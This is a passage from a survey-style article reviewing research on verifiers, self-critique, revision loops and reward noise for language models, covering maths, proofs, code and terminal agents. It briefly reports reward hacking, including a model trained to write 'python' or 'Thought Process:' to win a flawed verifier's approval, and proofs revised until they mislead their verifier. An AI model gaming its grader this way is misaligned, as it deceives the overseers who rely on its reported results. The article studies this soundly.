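The science results are harder to interpret. The untrained loop gained essentially nothing there, so the whole improvement depends on the trained verifier. But Qwen3-235B did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B, so size was a poor measure of generator strength on these questions. A verifier trained with reference solutions may also have learned facts that the generator lacks and passed them on in its feedback. Training the generator on the same science questions would have tested this, but the science comparison didn't include that condition.

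### Training the generator instead

In the mathematics experiments, training the generator led to higher accuracy than training the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the same training problems, rewarding correct final answers, until its accuracy stopped rising. With a single answer per problem, it then scored 10.8% on the Hardest problems and 37.2% on the Hard ones. The original generator scored 5.5% and 27.4% after up to 20 rounds with the trained verifier.

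A developer who could do only one training run for these problems would therefore have gained more by training the generator, and would also have avoided running the loop on every new question. The only argument for training the verifier instead would be that it takes less computation. The researchers note that verifiers write shorter outputs and often take less computation to train, but they do not compare the computation used to train each model.

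A verifier still helped after the generator was trained. A verifier trained in the same way from the improved model raised that model's accuracy significantly more than self-verification did, and the advantage grew over successive rounds.

The researchers then trained this generator further inside the loop, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The generator answers, receives feedback from a fixed verifier, revises, and earns a reward if the final answer matches the key. This teaches the generator to use feedback, but it also made its first answers more accurate when tested without a verifier. Their accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems (a relative gain of 37%) and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones (30%). The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

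The next table averages the two groups of problems and shows how much of this improvement depended on the trained verifier.

| How the generator was trained | First answer (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |

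Loop training with the model's own untrained feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first answers. Most of that gain therefore came from practice at revising, scored against the answer key, and little of it required a better verifier. The trained verifier mattered more once the loop was running, adding about 4 points after 20 rounds.

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with CoVerRL, which trains one model as both generator and verifier without an answer key. The majority answer serves as the label, and the model's own verdicts filter out doubtful labels. Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 50.1% to 76.8%, and revision then added only 2.8 points. Training on majority answers without the filter gave 73.8%, so the verifier added about 3 points by filtering labels and about 3 more through revision. The model's verdicts improved far more, from 54.0% to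 86.5% accuracy, but accepting all of the trained model's first answers would already have been right 76.8% of the time.

### Better verdicts or better feedback

Self-trained verification changes both the verdicts and the feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with oracle verdicts and varied only the feedback. On the Hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

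The verdicts were perfect in all three conditions, so all 8.4 points came from better repair. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck is feedback, and it explains why rewarding correct verdicts alone did so little. A developer who added only a more accurate accept-or-reject classifier would miss much of the benefit.

Training also improved the verdicts. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained verifier's acceptances were correct three to five times as often as the untrained verifier's. With the untrained verifier, scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stayed flat.

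A smaller verifier can work almost as well as a larger one. With the same generator, accuracy was 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter one. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, it was 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

The better use of extra attempts, revision or fresh answers, depended on the generator. The researchers compared the two with equal numbers of solutions, using the verifier to pick among the fresh ones. Revision worked better for the original Qwen3-8B and the generator trained in the loop, but not for the generator trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning, which did better with fresh answers. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this exception to the generator never having learned to use feedback. That cannot be the whole reason, because the original model had no loop training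 either. Rewarding only first answers may have weakened an ability the model already had. The trained verifier helped with both methods and all three generators.

### Systems that write proofs

A proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, so checking it against an answer key is not enough. Systems that write proofs in ordinary language therefore rely on a model to check every step. Several have reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but few of their experiments isolate the verifier's effect.

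*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which a verifier writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification. The model revises its proof in response, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes five reviews. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of its own 32 solutions.

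That difference does not measure the verifier's contribution, because the system also used different prompts, more computation and repeated revision. Even before the first review, it gave the model a second reasoning budget to improve its draft. Huang and Yang say critical errors seldom escape the verifier, but they have no quantitative results on this.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it more the closer its score came to the expert's. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invented the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score.

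The meta-verifier is the only part they tested separately. It raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. This is another case of better feedback without better verdicts, but the meta-verifier graded the analyses, and its grades had also been part of the verifier's training reward. The experiment did not measure whether better analyses led to more solved problems. When Wu and Raghunathan tried the idea in their own loop, with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, it had little effect.

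The DeepSeek verifier's scores also serve as the reward for training the generator, which learns to judge its own proofs as well. At test time, the final model both writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs, checks each 64 times, and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes every check. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. No experiment shows what it would have scored with a weaker verifier.

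Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, come closer to a controlled comparison. Their agent, Aletheia, runs Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a verifier that approves a proof or sends it to the reviser for minor fixes, in an agent that can also admit failure. On the 30 hard problems of IMO-ProofBench, Aletheia scored 95.1%, more than Deep Think reached with the same base model at any amount of computation tested. (InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* (2026) later gave the score as about 91.9%.)

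The base model was held fixed, so a better generator cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not separate the verifier's effect from those of the reviser and the new prompts, and the researchers could not precisely control how much computation Aletheia used. They report that a model notices flaws it missed while writing a proof if it judges the finished proof apart from its earlier reasoning. They suggest this may happen because training encourages models to bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

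### Proofs that deceive their own verifier

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, argue that revision itself can produce proofs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Each round removes whatever the verifier flagged, so the proof may end up looking sound while its central idea is still wrong. They call this a cognitive well. They cite a test in which Huang and Yang's system accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 hard IMO-ProofBench problems, although most of these proofs were completely wrong.

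One wrong proof passed the verifier because it included an admission that the solution was incomplete, with a list of what had been proved. The verifier sometimes checked only those partial results, found them true and accepted the proof. It accepted the proof in six of 20 further reviews, but never after the researchers deleted the admission.

At that rate, the proof would pass five reviews in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Retrying can still make such accidental passes common. The test that produced 28 acceptances ran the system up to 100 times on each problem. When Dang and colleagues ran it once per problem, it accepted 15 proofs, and an automatic grader judged 14 of them correct. The extra runs probably added mostly wrong proofs on problems that the generator could not solve, as happened with the programs that Stroebl and colleagues sampled.

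Dang and colleagues therefore use a strict grader. The table compares it with two alternatives on 1,000 graded solutions. A proof counts as correct if human graders gave it at least 6 of 7 points.

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Matches the human grade band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Strict grader that also sees three attempted solutions | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
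| Benchmark's own grader, with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader is the least accurate by the benchmark's measure, yet the researchers found that it worked better in their system than the second grader, though they give no figures for that comparison. They explain that a false rejection only adds another round, as with sampling until acceptance, and their system also keeps its earlier proofs and returns the best one. False alarms did more damage in Tanveer's experiment, where each revision replaced the previous answer.

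Their remedy for a cognitive well also does more than make verdicts stricter. When no proof earns three perfect scores in a row, the system picks out unproved claims that the best attempts depend on. It then tries to prove each claim and its opposite as separate problems, without showing the model the original proof. It gives any result to the generator for the next attempt.

Removing this step while allowing about 2.1 million tokens per problem cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 30 problems from 55% to 34.3%. This is the best-controlled result from any of these proof systems, but it does not isolate the verifier's effect, because proving a missing claim is part of solving the problem. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role, the system scored 87.6%, at about $9 per problem.

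The evidence that the original proof misleads the model is weaker. Of 73 extracted claims, the system settled 30 in isolation and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the whole problem. The researchers stress that it failed on 20 of the 30 when it saw those attempts. But it also settled 15 claims that it had failed to settle in isolation, so much of the change may be luck. Running the isolated test twice would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

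Repeated reviews by one model may add little to a single review. On *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of the cases where it accepted its own proof. Critiques from other models ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time. A developer choosing such a reviewer should test how well it checks proofs, because *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models that are better at writing proofs are not necessarily better at checking them.

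Verifiers can be reliable on research problems too. In *QED* (2026), a system with separate agents for proving and checking, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. With so few acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could be as high as 16%. The published count does not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

### When the missing part is the proof

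On the hardest problems, these verifiers often correctly reject a proof, but the system still cannot produce a better one. Shao and colleagues report that when their system failed to solve a problem fully, it could typically identify the real flaws in its proof. In those cases, it could not repair the flaws or find a new idea.

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad problems, and those solutions scored 98.3%. On a harder set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and a little over 82% of those were correct. The verifier kept many wrong answers from reaching the user, but it could not produce correct ones to replace them. It may also have rejected correct proofs for some of the exercises left without a solution.

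The 2026 IMO gives a rough way to compare the two limits. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) entered a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It writes 384 proofs of each problem and accepts one only if all 16 reviews give it full marks. If none passes, it revises the best for up to seven more rounds. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

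The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models each put the total at about 32. All of the excess came from the two failed problems, which suggests that the models share a blind spot. But the excess was only about 2 points, while complete proofs would have added 12. The verifier had already marked the two proofs as poor, giving them about 4 of the 14 available points.

More computation helped a little. The system kept searching after the contest and found a better proof of one problem, which independent mathematicians scored 4 out of 7, but its result on the other did not improve. Moshkov and colleagues also found that a second version of the model solved problems the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little. This suggests that a more varied generator helps more than additional samples from the same one.

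### Formal proof checking

A formal proof system removes uncertainty about verdicts. In Lean, the system most widely used in this research, the author writes the proof in a programming language and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel is therefore a sound verifier, like the programs that checked the planning puzzles.

Aarhus University reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, resolved long-standing open problems in mathematics on its own. A computer checked every proof, so a more accurate verdict could not have helped it solve more. Further progress on such problems has to come from a longer search, error messages that the generator can use, or a generator that proposes better steps.

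*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark, compares systems by using the Lean kernel to check every proof, whether it came from a single response by Gemini 3.1 Pro or from a search by AlphaProof, a specialized prover. It tests AlphaProof with 1,000 and with 16,000 search steps per attempt. The model and the checker stay the same, so any difference between those two scores comes only from searching longer.

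Formal checking can still fail when the mathematics is translated into a formal statement. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them proved by machine. Some statements were trivially true and others could not be proved. A pipeline that translates ordinary answers into Lean before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong even though every proof was valid.

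### How accurate a verifier must be as a reward

In verifier-in-the-loop training, the reward came from the answer key, so a wrong verdict could at most spoil a revision. When the verdict itself is the reward, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier's mistakes also train the generator. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and concluded that the type of mistake matters more than how many there are.

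Random verifier mistakes mostly slow learning down. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, r − f. Training works as long as that difference is positive, the same condition Yu and colleagues found for retries.

A model can still learn with a lot of this noise. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which reduces r − f to 0.2. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. With half of the rewards reversed, r − f is zero and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant, and its training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

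Verifier mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. In another case, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

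A verifier that looks accurate on a fixed test set can therefore still fail as a reward. A more accurate verifier may also improve training only slightly. The survey describes xVerify, a trained checker of final answers that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. By contrast, the Lean translation pipeline had a precision of only 84.5%, but using it to check majority answers trained one model almost as well as using the answer key, with an average of 35.4% on nine benchmarks against 35.6%.

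Whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts answers also matters. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. In one set of coding experiments with r − f held at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without noise. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' preference for a strict grader, although the 1.4-point difference is small.

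The judge's accuracy still matters to some extent. In one comparison, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, mostly on mathematics. This seriously weakens the evidence, because rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. A gain on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of the verifier's quality unless the experiment includes a random-reward control.

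## Code and terminal agents: errors missed and errors found but not fixed

Running a program against tests gives a verdict without asking a model, so researchers can keep the verdict fixed and change only the feedback. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using Python problems that came with a full set of tests. When a model explained its own failures before rewriting the program, the results were often no better than writing the same number of fresh programs. Explanations from a stronger model beat both approaches at every budget. The researchers also asked 16 people to explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. The whole gain came from better feedback, since the tests and the model writing the repairs were the same. Of 80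 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the human ones were plainly inaccurate. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution.

An agent working on a real task seldom has a full set of tests, so it must decide for itself what to check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this and recorded error detection and repair separately.

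### What ten agents caught and fixed

A terminal agent works by typing commands into a computer's command line and reading the output. Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. All ten used the same simple software, which did not tell them to check a finished solution. The researchers then analysed each run in four steps:

1. Three language models read the record of the run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution.
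2. A program replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system, and the benchmark's own tests scored the result.
3. The three models classified the agent's first round of checks after that point. The checks either exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result.
4. The benchmark's tests scored the final solution.

In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It filled in the two missing parts and ran the compiler, which rejected a line in the first part and printed the two expressions that did not match. The agent replaced that line, recompiled without errors and stopped.

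Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, so skipping the check was almost never the problem. On average, the checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then fixed 49.4% of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

Of 100 wrong first solutions, the first checks missed about 39, the agents caught but failed to fix 31, and they caught and fixed 30. Perfect detection would raise the number fixed to about 49 if the repair rate stayed the same, while perfect repair would raise it to about 61 if the detection rate stayed the same. Repair therefore looks like the better target, as the one-round formula predicts whenever the repair rate is lower than the detection rate.

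A passed check was weak evidence of success. About 90% of correct solutions passed, but so did more than a third of the wrong ones. Because only 32% of first solutions were correct, just 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The odds formula gives nearly the same figure.

### Different limits for weaker and stronger agents

The averages hide a difference that matters more than the averages themselves. In the table, the last column multiplies the two before it.

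| Agent | First solution correct (%) | Final solution correct (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) | Caught errors fixed (%) | Wrong solutions caught and fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 27 | 70 | 24 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 38 | 72 | 25 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 45 | 71 | 31 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 46 | 66 | 33 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 48 | 63 | 36 | 23 |
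| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 57 | 63 | 55 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 77 | 49 | 68 | 33 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49 | 78 | 58 | 71 | 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 79 | 54 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 79 | 50 | 75 | 37 |

All six Qwen models were better at catching errors than at fixing the ones they caught, while the four stronger agents were better at fixing than catching. GPT-5.5 caught half of its errors and fixed three-quarters of those. At these rates, perfect detection would let it fix 75% of its wrong solutions, and perfect repair would let it fix 50%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures are 24% and 70%. A developer using one of the stronger models should therefore look at error detection first, even though repair is the lower rate on average across the ten agents.

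The likely explanation is that the agents had different kinds of errors to find. A weak agent's first solution may crash or produce no file, which almost any check will expose. A strong agent has usually fixed such faults before it has a complete solution, and the remaining errors may come from a misread requirement or an unusual input it never tested. Luo and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so this is a guess, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers catch fewer of a strong generator's mistakes.

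### Why the other rate might not hold

The estimate for perfect detection is too high if newly caught errors are harder to fix than those already caught, which may be true of errors that produce no visible failure. The Coq compiler identified the faulty line, but if a check shows only that a total is wrong, the agent still has to find the cause.

Other features of the measurement push the estimate the opposite way. A repair counts as successful only if the final solution is correct. If a solution has two faults and the agent finds and fixes only one, the run counts as a failed repair, even though the agent simply missed the second fault. The judging models were also told to count an error as exposed if the output clearly showed it, even when the agent did not notice it at first. Some of the "failed repairs" may therefore be errors that the agent never recognized. Better checking would reduce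 both kinds of failure, so it could also raise the measured repair rate.

The detection rate also covers only the first round of checks, and agents often checked again. Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first and final solutions, but errors caught in the first round and then fixed account for only about 19 of those points. The agents must have fixed many errors that their first checks missed, so perfect first checks would add less than the simple calculation implies.

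The labels also contain errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judging models each got between 77% and 87% of the labels right. Luo and colleagues combined the models' votes, which should reduce the errors, but differences of a few points between agents may still be due to mislabeling.

### A correlation of 0.98

Across the ten agents, repair success correlated with final accuracy at 0.98, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of how important recovery is. The correlation does not show that better repair caused the higher accuracy, because other measures in the same data correlate with accuracy about as strongly. The accuracy of first solutions also correlates with final accuracy at 0.98, which would support improving the generator equally well. Detection correlates with final accuracy at about −0.92, which would mean, if read as causal, that catching more errors makes an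 agent worse.

A more capable model probably writes better first solutions, repairs more of its errors and leaves subtler ones behind, which would produce all three correlations. The link between repair and final accuracy is also partly automatic, since every successful repair adds a correct final solution. Only an experiment that changes the reviser alone could show whether repair matters most.

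### Training an agent to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen3.5 models to check and repair their own work. In their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, the model being trained (the student) first produces a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over on the same system, with instructions to check the solution, fix any fault and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, removed the instructions, and trained the student on GLM-5.2's part alone. For comparison, they trained the same models on runs of the same tasks that GLM-5.2 did from start to finish.

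| Accuracy on TerminalBench 2.1 (%) | Before training | Trained on complete GLM-5.2 runs | Trained on GLM-5.2's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |

Training on checks and repairs raised accuracy by 12.7 points on average. About 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions, even though the training examples began only after a first solution existed. The other 7.2 came from what the agents did after the first solution. The small models that learned to verify multiplication also became better generators.

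The result does not show whether checking or repair improved more. Each training example combined the two, and Luo and colleagues do not report detection and repair rates after training. GLM-5.2 was also a much stronger programmer than its students, so its repairs also taught them to write better code. Longer reasoning may explain part of the gain, since the trained agents wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before on tasks that all versions could solve. But it is unlikely to explain why they outperformed agents trained on complete runs, which wrote nearly as much.

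A smaller test supports starting from the student's own mistakes. The trained model reached 33.3% when GLM-5.2 checked and repaired solutions written by Qwen3.5-9B, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 also wrote the first solutions. In both cases, the training covered only the checks and repairs. The difference is modest compared with the variation between runs, but it fits Balcan and colleagues' argument that a verifier should learn from the generator it will check.

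### Tests that agents write for themselves

Many coding agents write new tests while they work, and these tests can serve as the verifier. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found little sign that writing more of them helps. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified and created test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created test files for 97.6%.

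Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. They encouraged some models to write test files and discouraged others. The new prompt changed whether the agent wrote any test files on 37% to 93% of issues, depending on the model. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any of the four models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The amount of computation changed substantially for three of the models.

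The study counted only new test files, so it does not show that checking was useless. An agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code with a short command. The results do mean that a developer cannot use the number of tests an agent writes to judge how well it checks its work.

Model-written tests are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a model's tests for an issue as correct only if they reproduced the bug and passed after the official fix, and if the tests of existing behaviour always passed. Tests that a model wrote directly met this standard in 13% of cases. An iterative method raised the average to between 23% and 46%, with higher rates after more iterations. A wrong test can reject a correct program, as happened with *Reflexion* on MBPP, but in *REAgent*'s experiments imperfect tests could still improve the final results.

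One reason may be that running code shows an agent more than whether the code passed. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that the agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition, so the files served partly to show what was happening inside the program. An earlier study of small programming problems, *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), fits this explanation. It found that models that debugged by following the values inside a running program did consistently better than models that saw only the outcome of their own tests, which could be biased.

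### Removing the verifier or the generator's memory

In most of these studies, the verifier and the reviser are the same agent. *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates them, which let the researchers remove one part at a time. The task is to edit a 3D scene in the graphics program Blender until it matches a goal image. A generator writes a program that changes the scene, Blender runs it, and a visual verifier compares the new picture with the goal and comments on the differences. The generator normally sees its 24 most recent messages, which contain its earlier programs and their results.

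The researchers tested each change on 280 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna. They measured the remaining error both by using an image-recognition model to compare the pictures' content and by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel.

| Change to the system | Increase in content error | Increase in pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Generator sees only 3 recent messages | 48.5% | 79.0% |
| Generator and verifier share one memory | 12.7% | 23.7% |
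| No visual verifier | 6.6% | 28.2% |

Shortening the generator's memory hurt performance far more than removing the verifier did. The evidence that the verifier helped at all is mixed. The full system beat the version without a verifier on more tasks than it lost (159 to 118 on content and 161 to 117 on pixels), but the uncertainty ranges for both average differences include zero.

The comparison understates the value of checking, because the system without a visual verifier still had another checker, a program called the execution refiner. It records which changes to the scene took effect, proposes corrections when one change has overwritten another, and runs them to confirm that they work. In a separate test on 27 harder tasks, switching the refiner off raised the average pixel error by 72%, and the full system did better on 24 of them. The refiner both checks and repairs, so the difference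 cannot be credited to verification alone.

The memory result also supports only a narrow conclusion. With a memory of three messages, the generator may have no record of which edits it has tried and may repeat a failed one. The result is evidence that a record of past attempts helps, but it is little evidence of what a more capable generator would add. Removing a part shows how much the system depends on it, but a developer deciding what to improve needs to know how much a better version would help.

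### Self-critique that flags almost nothing

*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested a form of checking in which a model pauses every three steps to fill in a checklist about its own work. The models were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, and the 60 problems covered mathematics, logic, planning, finance, scientific papers and software. Huang examined 100 of Qwen's reflections and found that 90 were stock phrases saying everything was on track. Reflection changed Qwen's answer in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and changed Llama's in none of 60.

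Further experiments on 300 problems used separate checking and repair steps. The checks included a model's opinion, running code, fixed rules and a second model. In most versions, only 11% to 16% of the answers sent for repair were correct afterward. Two versions with Llama did better, at 22% and 44%, but each sent only nine answers for repair. These figures resemble the low success rates of revisions on hard mathematics, but they are not exact repair rates because some of the answers sent for repair may already have been correct.

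Huang also reports that the checks wrongly accepted answers in 76% to 98% of cases, and concludes that models cannot verify their own work by any method. That range counts answers that a check marked correct but that scored below full marks, not how many wrong answers the checks missed. The paper does not make clear what total the count is divided by. One version gave the checker the correct answer, and its error rate was still 87%.

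The scoring explains much of this. Answers to questions about scientific papers could earn partial credit, but a mostly right answer still counted as wrong. On the software problems, these methods wrote prose where the scoring program required a code change, so they scored zero regardless of what they wrote. Average scores were about 20%, so a checker that accepted everything would have been "wrong" about 80% of the time. The count of empty reflections is better evidence that the self-critique failed.

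Changing how the models produced answers did raise accuracy. Among Huang's designs that tracked the model's reasoning and assumptions, the best averaged 18.7% across the two models. Having the models write Python programs for the mathematics and finance problems raised the average to 28.0%. One problem asked how many different numerators appear when every repeating decimal with a four-digit pattern is written as a fraction in lowest terms, with only the last three digits of the count given as the answer. Qwen wrote three programs that tried every case. Two printed the correct answer, 392, and one printed 776, so the system chose 392 by majority vote. Without code, Qwen used a shortcut that counted only some of the numerators, got 6,000 and so answered 0. The code calculated the answer here, which makes it a better generator, although Huang treats running code as a form of verification.

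## Reflection inside a reasoning model's own chain of thought

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, can check their work without a separate verifier or a second prompt. Within one long chain of thought, a model may reach an answer, write "wait", work through the problem again, and then keep or change the answer. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, and rechecking can emerge without being rewarded directly.

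The parts of the loop are harder to test when a single chain of thought contains the solution, the verdict and the revision, because a researcher can't replace the verifier and leave everything else alone. Researchers can still compare the first answer in the chain with the last, insert a hint partway through, or change what the training rewards.

### Do reflections correct answers or confirm them?

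Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model read each chain of thought and marked every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from one, without having to solve the problem or judge the answer. In a sample of 426 marked answers, people agreed with about 94% of the markings. A program then compared each marked answer with the answer key.

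In this study, reflection means everything after the first marked answer. More than 90% of reflections were *confirmatory*, meaning the model reached a correct answer again or repeated the same wrong one. *Corrective* reflections, which changed a wrong answer to a correct one, usually made up less than 2% of reflections. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

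| Model | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Net reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 |

The 2% figure understates the effect of reflection because it is a share of all reflections, and most of them follow an answer that is already correct. The models also reflected more on easy problems. Magistral-Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per solution on MATH-500 but only 3.9 times on AIME 2024. The last column of the table is a fairer measure, and it shows that reflection removed up to about a fifth of the errors.

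Some of these corrections may not be real. If the marking model labels an intermediate result as an answer, that result counts as a wrong first answer and the true answer counts as a correction. Kang and colleagues also tested reflection more directly by using a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as an answer appeared. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the solutions were 30% shorter. The two methods give different results on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the first and final answers had differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points. Averaged across benchmarks, both methods show a gain from reflection of between 3 and 4 points for this model.

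### Later measurements

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *FoE*. They tested Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using AIME 2025 and the science questions in GPQA. Among cases where the first and later solutions were not both correct, later solutions turned a wrong answer into a correct one 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and a correct answer into a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time.

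These figures imply that later solutions repaired only about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions. They don't give a damage rate, because they omit the cases in which a correct answer survived. The result also seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 67.9% to 70.8%. One possible reason is that a model can write a wrong alternative and still submit its first answer.

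A second experiment in *FoE* is more informative because the researchers supplied the verdict by inserting text into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it contained an early mistake. While the model was still writing its first solution, it corrected the mistake 67% of the time. In later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time. In another 64% of those later cases, it changed the wording but continued with the faulty reasoning, and in the other 31% it changed nothing or denied the error. Better detection alone would therefore have helped very little in later solutions.

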